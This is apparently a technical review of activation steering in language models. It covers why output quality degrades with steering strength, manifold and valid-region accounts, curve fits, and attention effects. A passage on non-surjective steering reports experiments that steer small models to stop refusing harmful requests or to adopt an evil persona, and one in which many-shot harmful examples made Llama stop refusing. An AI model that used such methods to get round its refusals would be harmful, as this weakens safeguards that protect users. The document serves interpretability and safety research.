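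Suppose two prompts have activations (0, 5) and (0, −5), v is (1, 0), and we ignore R. After division by length, m = 1 gives roughly (0.20, 0.98) and (0.20, −0.98), which are still very different. At m = 100 they are (0.999, 0.05) and (0.999, −0.05), so the model would predict nearly the same next word for both. In the limit, every prompt leads to the same probabilities, determined only by v. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models with m = 200, the most likely next words included "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" for the concept of mathematics, and "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil.

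This limit explains the plateaus. Once the probabilities stop changing, so do the losses on both reference answers, and therefore the preference and utility log-odds. The limit may also explain why Bigelow and colleagues saw the rate of in-character answers drift to 0.5. In their data, "Yes" is the in-character answer to half of the questions and "No" to the other half. A model whose output no longer depends on the question gives the same mix of "Yes" and "No" every time, so its answers fit the persona half the time on average, whatever the mix is.

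The proof covers a vector added to the residual stream. Scaled weight changes may behave slightly differently, because the vector they add depends on the input. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so a change to the down-projection can add only a vector of limited length, and the prompt may keep some influence at any strength. The curve would still flatten, but because of this limit rather than for the reason given in the proof.

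### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral with up to 8 billion. They made steering vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, medicine and computer programming. They computed each vector as the difference of means between 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that didn't, and added it at every token of the prompt.

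As predicted, cross-entropy loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest near m = 0 in every model, rose as steering got stronger in either direction, and levelled off at large strengths. Accuracy on the MMLU exam also fell as steering toward evil got stronger.

Individual words also mostly behaved as predicted. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tracked the eight most likely tokens at m = 200, and most peaked at a lower strength while a few kept rising. Since nearly all of these tokens were related to the concept, the plots don't directly test whether unrelated words peak earlier. The theory also predicts that the words with the highest M will dominate, which was true when steering in the last layer but generally not in a middle layer.

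The prediction of an S-shaped curve for the concept as a whole had the weakest support, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it as "more often true than false". They sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. A single related word was enough to count, even in a sentence that made no sense, so this test doesn't measure utility. Steering in early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and lying gave messier results than joy. In some cases a dash or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated into punctuation before the concept appeared.

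One exception was mostly a measurement error. As steering toward evil got stronger, the concept seemed to appear early in the smallest Gemma 3 model's outputs, then recede, then return. The early outputs contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had counted as evil. Giving the judge examples of related words that should not count removed most of the early rise.

### Can a little steering improve utility?

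According to the theorem, any steering raises the loss on the training data. Yet Xu and colleagues saw utility rise slightly in some runs when m moved a little from zero. These results are compatible for two reasons.

One is that utility, as Xu and colleagues measure it, depends on two reference answers, while the theorem concerns an average over everything the model might have to predict. Steering can improve the prediction of some texts while making the average worse. In the restaurant example, m = 0.1 lowers the loss on "good" by 0.048 and raises the average loss by only 0.002. This is typical of small strengths, because the average loss grows with the square of m, whereas the loss on a particular text usually changes in proportion to m, rising in one direction of steering and falling in the other. The combined probability of the two reference answers would peak at m = 0 only if the effects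 of steering on them cancelled exactly.

Turner and colleagues found such a local improvement when they steered GPT-2-XL toward weddings with m = 1. They tested it on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a word related to weddings. The steered model predicted wedding-related sentences better than the unsteered model did, and unrelated ones about as well. But *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* reports that steering Llama 3 8B at m = 1 worsened perplexity on almost all the topics tested, including behaviours that the vectors were meant to encourage.

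Utility can rise as steering moves away from zero in either direction. Suppose the favourable and the unfavourable reference answer each have a probability of 0.1, with M = 2 and M = −2, and all other texts have M = 0. Steering to m = 0.5 raises the combined probability of the pair from 0.20 to 0.28, because the favourable answer gains more than the unfavourable one loses. Steering to m = −0.5 has the same effect with the roles reversed. The utility log-odds rise by 0.43 in both cases, although the model is no better at writing reviews.

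The other reason is that real models are not perfectly trained, so the slope of the loss at m = 0 need not be zero. The slope equals the average of M under the model's predictions minus its average in the data. Suppose "superb" follows in 20 percent of cases in the data, "good" in 30 percent and "served" in 50 percent, while the model still predicts 10, 30 and 60. The slope is then 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Steering toward praise lowers the average loss until m reaches about 0.4, because it corrects a bias in the model. Xu and colleagues used models further trained to follow instructions and tested them on answers to survey-like questions and instructions, so there was no particular reason for the predictions to match the data.

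Such a bias would fit Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the unsteered activation is slightly off the best position for utility. Measuring the loss on many other good answers to the same prompts would test this, since a real improvement should lower the loss on most of them.

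## What counts as the valid region, and how can one tell that an activation has left it?

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of utility to activations leaving the valid region. This explanation is circular if bad text is the only evidence that an activation has left. An independent test could check whether the activation is reachable, meaning that some prompt produces exactly that activation, or typical, meaning that it lies close to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Neither property is the same as being valid, but papers use "manifold" for all three.

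### Steered activations match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches none that a prompt could produce. (A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space.) Because the vocabulary and prompt length are both finite, one could in principle list every prompt and the activations it produces. Activations are vectors of real numbers, and a list of points takes up no volume in a continuous space. Nearly all of activation space therefore consists of points that no prompt produces, which Mishra and colleagues call holes.

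Suppose activations were single numbers and only three prompts existed, producing activations of 0, 1 and 2.5. Adding a steering vector of 1 to the first activation would give exactly the second. But only six nonzero vectors (±1, ±1.5 and ±2.5) could turn one of these activations into another, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous range would do so with probability zero.

Real steering vectors aren't random, because people compute them from the model's own activations. With a single pair of prompts, a match is even guaranteed. The vector is then the difference between two activations, and adding it once to the "Hate" activation gives exactly the "Love" activation. Mishra and colleagues therefore assume at least two prompts on each side of the contrast. For any steered prompt and any candidate prompt, they consider the squared distance

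$$g(\Theta) = \big\| r'(\Theta) - \big(r(\Theta) + m\,v(\Theta)\big) \big\|^2$$

where Θ stands for the model's weights, r′ is the candidate's activation, r is the steered prompt's activation before the vector v is added at this token, and v is a difference of means. If the model uses smooth non-linear functions, as most do, g is real-analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series around every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which g is not zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one for every pair of prompts. Randomly initialised weights then give an exact match with probability zero. An earlier result lets them extend this to trained weights. The pairs of prompts are countable, so adding up all the zero probabilities still gives zero.

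Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but there is a proof that the match almost surely fails at the next. The proof assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side of the contrast. Prompts for chat models usually violate this assumption because they begin with the same marker, but a weaker assumption would probably be enough. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round, but a check on a model compressed to four-bit precision gave similar results.

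The theorem doesn't establish how far a steered activation is from the nearest reachable one. To find out, Mishra and colleagues steered three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, either to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an evil persona. They then searched for a prompt that would produce the resulting activations, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position at a time. The search recovered the prompt from unsteered activations in every case, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. The closest candidate was usually the original token, so steering had moved the activations away from those of their own prompt without bringing them close to those of another.

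Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt. With 32 or more, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Similar behaviour can come from quite different activations, so they warn against taking the success of steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same.

Reachability is still a poor guide to quality. The theorem holds for any nonzero m, so even steering with m = 0.0001 leaves the reachable set, although it would barely change the model's output probabilities. With the paper's persona vectors, the Llama and Gemma models wrote usable text at m = 1 and "garbage" at m = 2, but both settings leave the reachable set. Reachable activations can also lead to bad text. A prompt of random characters produces reachable activations, and the model may well continue the prompt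 with more nonsense.

### Staying close to ordinary activations

Xu and colleagues use a definition that leaves room for small changes. They assume that, at a given layer, there is a low-dimensional set M such that

$$\Pr\big[d(h, M) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where h is the activation for an input that the model handles stably, d is distance, and ε and δ are small. In words, nearly all such activations lie within ε of M. This region has some thickness, so a steered activation can stay inside it.

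They connect the region to quality by further assuming that each activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how well the rest of the model can decode it and never increases with distance from M. They test this empirical claim by fitting decay curves to the measured log-odds. If it is false, an activation can be typical without being valid, or the reverse.

One reason for doubt is that ordinary distance treats all directions alike, while a model can be a million times more sensitive to some than to others. Moving a long way in a direction that later layers ignore would take an activation far from M and do no harm. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, propose measuring distance by the change in the output instead. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, a small step s has the squared length

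$$s^\top J^\top J\, s$$

so a step that leaves the output unchanged has length zero. This is a sensible way to plan a path, but it can't provide an independent explanation of bad output, because the output is already part of the definition.

Whether M exists is also uncertain. Oozeer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that activations lie on a true smooth surface, only that one can learn a useful approximation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the word "manifold" partly convention "and partly hope". Xu and colleagues concede that their assumption may fail for extremely large or diverse models.

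### Straight and curved paths between days of the week

The best evidence about the region's shape comes from concepts whose values have a known order. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in a late layer. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, which formed a loop with neighbouring days next to each other. They did the same for months, and fitted open curves for letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

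Then they moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Probability passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In some tasks, near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens together became more probable than any single answer.

Longer moves in a straight line go farther from the valid region. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Tuesday would be 0.10 from the circle, while the midpoint of a line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.78 from it. The line returns to the circle at Thursday, so distance from the region can fall again as steering gets stronger. Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting the steered path meet M at more than one strength.

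To score naturalness, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve, this time through the average output distributions of the unsteered model. For each steered distribution p, they found the nearest distribution q on that curve and computed the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$D(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If p gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.11. A path's score is the sum of the distances along it, and paths with lower scores are more natural.

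| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path scored about 2.8 times higher on average, but the two methods differed in more than shape. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the entire activation on the straight path, whereas on the curved path they changed only the 64 components in which activations varied most and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the unnatural output may therefore come from erasing information about the prompt. Ordinary activation addition doesn't erase this information, so these numbers probably overstate the harm caused by steering in a straight line.

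Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a sequence of natural output distributions and searching for activations that would produce it. For days of the week, the resulting path matched the curve through the activations with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The curve was also the better match in the other three tasks. This suggests that typical and valid activations largely coincide here. But the search covered only 32 of the directions in which ordinary activations vary most, so it could not have found valid activations outside those directions.

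The averages probably don't match any prompt, yet the model gives natural answers from them. Naturalness is a narrower standard than utility, which also includes relevance to the prompt. A model steered toward Tuesday scores well on naturalness if it answers "Tuesday" with its usual confidence, even if the prompt asked for the day four days after Monday.

Oozeer and colleagues repeated the four tasks with a geometry learned from output distances, without giving the method the order of the answers. Their paths were more natural than those of the earlier methods for days and months but less natural for letters and ages. In all four tasks, their paths gave the target answer a higher probability at the end. The right shape therefore seems unsettled even for these simple concepts. Bhalla and colleagues found curved structures for colours and temperatures in the same model, but Wurgaft and colleagues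 leave traits such as sycophancy to future work. Days have an obvious order, but it is much less clear what curve to fit for sycophancy or for the praise in a restaurant review.

### Steering a distribution of numbers

In the weekday experiments, a straight path could put probability on the wrong answers. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler side effect in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve.

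They then took activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300, aiming for a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation. The mean reached 500, but the distribution became much wider. Steering along the curve kept the width close to its target.

The widening is a little surprising. Suppose the logits followed the logarithm of the normal distribution exactly and depended linearly on the activation, as they do in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. A point halfway between the two activations would then have the average of their logits, which is

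$$\frac{1}{2}\left[-\frac{(x-300)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(x-700)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{200^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The last term is the same for every x, so softmax cancels it and leaves a normal distribution with mean 500 and an unchanged standard deviation. By this calculation, a straight path would have worked perfectly. The widening must come from something the calculation leaves out, perhaps the normalisation before the logits or inaccurate logits for very improbable numbers.

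A valid activation can also produce a wide distribution. When Sarfati and colleagues abruptly switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to 700, the unsteered model's predictions also widened, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model produces wide distributions even without steering when the evidence conflicts. Straight steering moved the activations off the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but they may still have been in the much larger region from which the model makes sensible predictions.

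### Why length and angle matter separately

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separate the two by writing an activation h as its length r times a unit vector u. They measure alignment with the steering direction by c, the cosine of the angle between u and that direction.

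If h starts at right angles to the steering direction, adding enough of the vector to reach a cosine of c multiplies the length by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

The activation becomes 5% longer for c = 0.3 and 40% longer for c = 0.7. The same vector also turns longer activations less. If m times the vector has length 10, adding it turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees and one of length 100 by less than 6 degrees.

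To find out where models store concepts, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on activations from seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length were close to chance.

Several recent methods steer by rotating activations without changing their length, but letting the length grow may work better. Aparin and Gaintseva steered every token to the same cosine, either restoring the original length or keeping the extra length. At high cosines, restoring the length increased perplexity on Wikipedia text much more. They then varied only the length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 1.2 times its original length cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with leaving the length unchanged, while scores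 for the steered behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Since 1.2 was the largest factor they tried, the best value may be higher. They steered at only one layer in each model.

An activation's length can matter even though later layers normalise their input. Multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 doesn't change the next layer's normalised input, so the layer produces the same update as before. But that update is added to a longer vector, so it changes the vector's direction less. An update of length 5 at right angles turns an activation of length 10 by 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 3 degrees. Lengthening an activation therefore reduces every later layer's influence on the final direction.

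Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, which gives the next layer the same mixture of concept and context at any length. Alternatively, later layers may respond badly to the unusual direction, and a longer activation may limit the damage by giving their updates less weight. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The activation that kept its natural length produced the worse predictions, which is a problem for any definition of validity based on closeness to ordinary activations.

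### Signs that an activation has left

The easiest check is the size of the change relative to the residual stream, $\|\Delta h\| / \|h\|$. Unlike m, this ratio means the same for a steering vector, a LoRA adapter and a weight edit. A change half as long as the activation can turn it by at most 30 degrees, but a change longer than the activation can reverse it. In the *They Infer What You Meant* experiment, replies broke down at a ratio between 1 and 1.5, but that threshold won't hold for every model because direction matters too. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier findings that small steering steps can leave the logits almost unchanged while large ones break the output.

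One can also compare a steered activation with a sample of ordinary ones. The steered activation may have left the valid region if it lies further from the sample than other ordinary activations do. The comparison should account for how much each direction normally varies, since a shift of 1 is unremarkable in a direction with a standard deviation of 10 but extreme in one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sample should come from the same layer and similar token positions. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the first token's activation has an unusual length in Llama and Qwen models, and that activation lengths vary far more in Gemma than in the other two families. Even a good comparison detects only atypical activations, some of which will be harmless.

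A more direct sign is output that ignores the prompt. One can test for this by giving the steered model two unrelated prompts, such as a request for a recipe and a question about tax law, and comparing its next-token predictions. Without steering, the predictions should be very different. If they become nearly the same, the activation no longer carries what the prompt asked for, as happened when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered with m = 200. This test needs no sample of ordinary activations, but it may detect the problem late, because a model can start repeating itself while its words still depend on the prompt. Steering is also meant to make the predictions somewhat more alike by favoring words that belong to the concept, so the comparison works best after removing those words.

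## Does leaving the valid region explain the loss of utility?

Xu and colleagues test their explanation indirectly. They derive formulas for preference and utility from it and check how well these fit the measured curves, but they never measure how far a steered activation is from the valid region.

### The validity-decay formulas

They picture steering as moving an activation along a straight line that starts in or near the region and may cross it again. Their formula for average validity at strength m is

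$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_\pm)^2}{L_\pm}\right)^{-p_\pm}$$

D is 1 where the line crosses the region, at m = m±, and falls toward 0 as m moves away. L± sets how far one can steer before validity drops noticeably. It is large if the line runs nearly parallel to the region and small if the line cuts across it. p± sets how fast validity falls further out, where D shrinks in proportion to $m^{-2p}$. Each parameter has separate values for positive and negative m, because a model can be easier to steer one way than the other. Xu and colleagues chose this function, the rational quadratic, because it is smooth, always positive and decays slowly; they did not derive it from how a transformer works.

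The two log-odds are then

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_u D_u(m) + b_u$$

Here α is how far one unit of steering moves the activation along the direction that encodes the preference, β is where the unsteered activation lies along that direction, and b is what remains when validity is zero. β_u and b_u are the corresponding quantities for utility. D_u has the same form as D but its own parameters.

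The utility formula has no counterpart to αm because Xu and colleagues assume that utility also has a direction in activation space and that steering vectors for a trait are typically almost at right angles to it. Adding such a vector barely moves the activation along the utility direction, so in the formula steering can change utility only through validity.

Suppose m± = 0, L = 4 and p = 1 for both curves, with α = 1, β = b = 0, β_u = 3 and b_u = −2.

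| m | Validity D | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | −1.82 |

Preference rises almost in proportion to m at first and peaks at m = 2. It then declines because validity falls faster than αm grows. Utility falls from the start and approaches −2. If m₊ were 0.5 instead of 0, utility would first rise from 0.82 to 1, so the formula can fit the small gains that Xu and colleagues saw near m = 0.

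What happens to preference under very strong steering depends on p. For large m the formula is approximately

$$\alpha L^{p}\, m^{1-2p} + b$$

so preference grows without limit if p is below 1/2, levels off at α√L + b if p is exactly 1/2, and returns to b if p is above 1/2. In the example, preference at m = 100 would be 14.1 with p = 1/4, 2.0 with p = 1/2 and 0.04 with p = 1. Utility goes to b_u in every case.

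### How much do the good fits prove?

Xu and colleagues report the fit as R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that predicts no better than the data's average. They fitted 42 preference curves and 42 utility curves, covering two models, three datasets and seven versions of steering. R² was at least 0.95 for 36 of the preference curves and at least 0.96 for all of the utility curves. The lowest was 0.83, for the preference curve of a LoRA adapter trained on the psychopathy data.

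These are good fits, but the formulas are very flexible. D has six parameters, three for each sign of m, which brings the preference formula to nine and the utility formula to eight. Requiring the two halves to meet at m = 0 removes one from each. The measured curves are smooth, with a bend or two on each side, and many functions with as many parameters would fit them closely.

Preference and utility also have separate decay functions. If validity is a property of the activation, the same decay function D should fit both, which would reduce the total from 17 parameters to 11. A good fit with a shared D would be much better evidence for the validity explanation, because one function would have to account for both the point at which preference stops rising and the rate at which utility falls.

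A high R² also cannot confirm that steering has no direct effect on utility. Suppose the steering vector in the example overlaps slightly with the utility direction, so the true utility is (3 − 0.2m)D − 2. At m = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, this gives 1, 0.24, −0.70, −1.56 and −1.92. A pure decay curve with L = 2.8 and p = 0.97 comes within 0.06 of all five values, for an R² of 0.999, because its faster loss of validity mimics the effect of the overlap.

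### Transfer to new prompts

In a harder test, Xu and colleagues fit all 84 curves on training data and used them, unchanged, to predict the results on test prompts.

| Type of change | Preference curves with R² below 0 | Lowest preference R² | Utility curves with R² below 0 | Lowest utility R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 1 of 18 | −0.14 | 0 of 18 | 0.37 |
| LoRA | 3 of 12 | −0.56 | 0 of 12 | 0.95 |
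| Local fine-tuning | 5 of 12 | −12.03 | 3 of 12 | −3.07 |

The curves for vectors usually transfer well. The worst failure was an R² of −12.03, for preference on AxBench with a fine-tuned weight matrix in Qwen. The squared errors there were 13 times as large as those from predicting the test average at every strength. But when Xu and colleagues fitted the formula directly to the same test results, R² was 0.99, so the formula can describe both curves, but with different parameters.

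Xu and colleagues suggest that changes which depend on the input are more sensitive to the choice of prompts. This is plausible, because a weight change pushes each activation in its own direction, so different activations may leave the region at different strengths. Overfitting could also contribute. AxBench has only 64 training examples per concept, and a fine-tuned matrix has millions of entries that could memorise them, so preference may rise much more steeply on the training answers than on new ones. The failures don't refute the idea of a valid region in either case, but they do mean that the fitted values of L and p are not constants of the model that can be measured once and reused.

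### The same curve without a valid region

Ordinary normalisation can produce the preference formula with no loss of validity at all. Suppose an activation h has length r and is at right angles to a steering vector v of length 1. The steered activation h + mv then has length √(r² + m²), and dividing by this length gives

$$\frac{h + m v}{\sqrt{r^2 + m^2}} = \frac{1}{r}\,(h + m v)\left(1 + \frac{m^2}{r^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

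If the model computes its logits from this vector, the difference between the logits of two one-token answers has the form (αm + β)D(m), with m± = 0, L = r² and p = 1/2. This is exactly the preference formula of Xu and colleagues with b = 0. If h is not perpendicular to v, the formula is otherwise the same, but m± is no longer zero and L is the squared length of the part of h perpendicular to v.

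In this derivation, D is the share of the original activation that remains after the division, which is 0.71 when m equals r and 0.20 when m is five times r. It does not depend on how well the model can decode the activation. The value p = 1/2 is also the one for which preference levels off, as it does in the measured curves.

The match is exact only when steering acts just before the final normalisation. When it acts earlier, the layers in between add their own updates, and at any layer, utility is not a simple difference between two logits. Still, a good fit to the preference curve is hardly evidence for a valid region if a model without one would fit just as well. Fitted values of p close to 1/2 would suggest normalisation as the explanation, while values far from 1/2 would need a different one.

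One comparison by Aparin and Gaintseva agrees with this arithmetic. Adding a fixed vector gave very similar results whether or not they then restored each activation's original length. But another length-preserving method, which turns every token's activation by the same angle, gave much higher perplexity at large strengths, although the average cosine with the steering direction was the same. So it also matters how the push is spread over the tokens, which average length and angle don't measure.

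### Distance from ordinary activations

A direct test of the region account would start by measuring distance. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

where μ is the average of a sample of ordinary activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. It measures a shift in each direction in units of how much activations normally vary there. An activation counts as in-distribution if its distance is below the 95th percentile of the sample. One weakness is that the method first reduces the activations to their main directions of variation. A large move in one of the discarded directions, where ordinary activations hardly vary, would be a clear departure from the region, and the measurement would miss it.

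*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks several quantities as m rises, including movement along the steering direction, the total size of the change to the activation, and how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. These measurements are close to the evidence needed to test the region account, but the size of the change is only the distance from the starting point, which could be large even if the activation is still inside the region.

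Distance from the valid region would not settle the question on its own, because some departures do no harm. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the simplest case. If the next weight matrix W multiplies a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding any amount of v leaves the result unchanged. They also found that three common ways of altering activations, one of them based on mean differences, all moved activations away from their natural distribution. Such methods often still produce the intended behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that a signal that measures only divergence responds to both harmless and harmful departures.

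The direction of a departure from the valid region can matter more than its size. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which a small change to a steering vector has the largest effect. They computed the second derivatives, with respect to the vector, of a loss that was low if the model began its answer with a word typical of the wanted behaviour. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the most sensitive direction they found was 50 to 3,727 times as sensitive as the least sensitive. The 15 most sensitive directions contained only 1 to 5 percent of a difference-of-means vector's squared length but caused a disproportionate share of the change in next-token probabilities. Removing them leaves a vector with a cosine similarity of more than 0.974 to the original, so the two vectors move an activation almost equally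 far and in almost the same direction.

The valid region may well be thin in the sensitive directions and thick in the others, but using this to explain the loss of utility defines the region by the output, which makes the explanation circular again.

Ding and colleagues found differences between types of vector that are consistent with this explanation. On Llama models, difference-of-means vectors often left general ability almost unchanged, while vectors based on the main directions of variation caused larger losses. But the researchers did not give the vectors equal lengths, so the larger losses may simply reflect stronger steering.

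### Overlap with what the task needs

Steering may also damage a task because it changes something the task depends on, even if the activation stays in the region. The best evidence comes from attention. To decide how much to draw on each earlier token, an attention head (one of several units in a layer that do this in parallel) computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to. The dot product of query and key is a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If one adds mr to the query, the score of token j changes by

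$$\frac{m\, r^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where k_j is the token's key and d is the number of entries in it. Equal changes to all scores cancel in the softmax, so attention shifts only if r favours some keys over others. Suppose a price in the prompt has a score of 2, a filler word has a score of 0, and each unit of steering lowers the score of the price by 1. The price then gets 88 percent of the attention without steering, 73 percent at m = 1, and 27 percent at m = 3.

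Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found shifts of this kind when they steered queries. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of the attention, and stronger steering moved more of that attention to the other tokens. One steered model answered that a maths problem didn't give the cost of a pizza, although the cost was in the prompt. An answer like this can be fluent, so checking for gibberish would not catch the error.

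They then removed the components of the steering vectors that most strongly shifted attention from the important tokens to the others, but only in the fifth of the heads most at risk. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 59.6 without steering, 26.6 with the original vectors and 55.5 with the corrected ones. The power-seeking score, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 1.83, 2.55 and 2.51 respectively. In a separate test on these heads, the removed component caused most of the loss of utility, and the remaining component produced most of the steering effect.

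This result is hard to explain by distance, since the corrected vectors kept most of their length. It also casts doubt on the assumption that steering has no direct effect on utility. When the researchers tried to prevent attention from shifting at all, they lost most of the steering effect, so steering and the tasks evidently relied on some of the same directions. How far the result extends beyond queries remains uncertain. Xu and colleagues add their vectors to the residual stream, which changes queries, keys, the information that attention passes on and the input to the MLP all at once. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

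### Probability piling onto a few tokens

The third possible cause needs no damage inside the network. As in the simplified model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, steering may just take probability from words that a good answer needs. That model's loss grows with the square of m near zero, and so does the loss in the validity-decay formula, which for m± = 0 and small m is

$$\beta_u D_u(m) + b_u \approx \beta_u + b_u - \frac{\beta_u\, p}{L}\, m^2$$

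Both explanations predict the same shape of utility curve for weak steering and, once normalisation is included, a plateau for very strong steering. The curve's shape is therefore of little use for choosing between them.

None of this rules the region out, and the experiments with weekdays and number distributions still count in its favour.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

All three causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the steering strength. A researcher could isolate the effect of piled-up probability by leaving the activations alone and adding a bias to the logits. The bias would raise the logits of concept words until the preference log-odds on the answer pairs matched those of an activation-steered model, and the researcher would then compare the two models' utility. The biased model's activations are ordinary, and its attention is undisturbed. If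 it loses as much utility as the steered model, leaving the valid region explains none of the loss at that strength. Any additional loss in the steered model must come from inside the network.

Random vectors can test whether distance alone is enough to explain the loss of utility. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors produced an average gain in the target behaviour of only 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the steering vectors. The region account predicts that random vectors scaled to the same Mahalanobis distance as the steering vector, rather than the same length, would cause a similar loss of utility. The random vectors in the deception experiment already suggest that equal length is not enough. *How Far Can You Steer?* also matched controls on off-target KL, but that would be a mistake here because KL measures the disturbance that the experiment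 is meant to explain.

Separating the effects of distance and overlap would require several vectors for the same concept, scaled to give equal preference. Some should move activations far from the ordinary sample while barely shifting attention away from the tokens the task needs, and others should do the reverse. The region account predicts more damage from the first group, and the overlap account predicts more from the second. A second test would be to move steered activations back toward ordinary ones, holding preference fixed, and check whether utility recovers.

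## How much ability do models lose when they are steered?

Average measured losses on the MMLU exam range from nothing detectable to about 20 percentage points, and steering for some individual behaviours can lower scores by far more. Much of this variation seems to come from how researchers chose the steering strength.

### Steering at the default strength

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer at the strength its maker recommends. Auto Steer is a commercial tool from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The user describes a behaviour in plain language, and Auto Steer generates examples with and without it, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets, and sets those features to new values while the model runs.

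The researchers used 14 descriptions of behaviour, such as "concise and direct", and 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters reasoned in writing before they chose an answer. GPT-4o-mini graded this reasoning from 1 to 5, separately for the behaviour and for coherence.

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
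| Llama 8B | none | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | none | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

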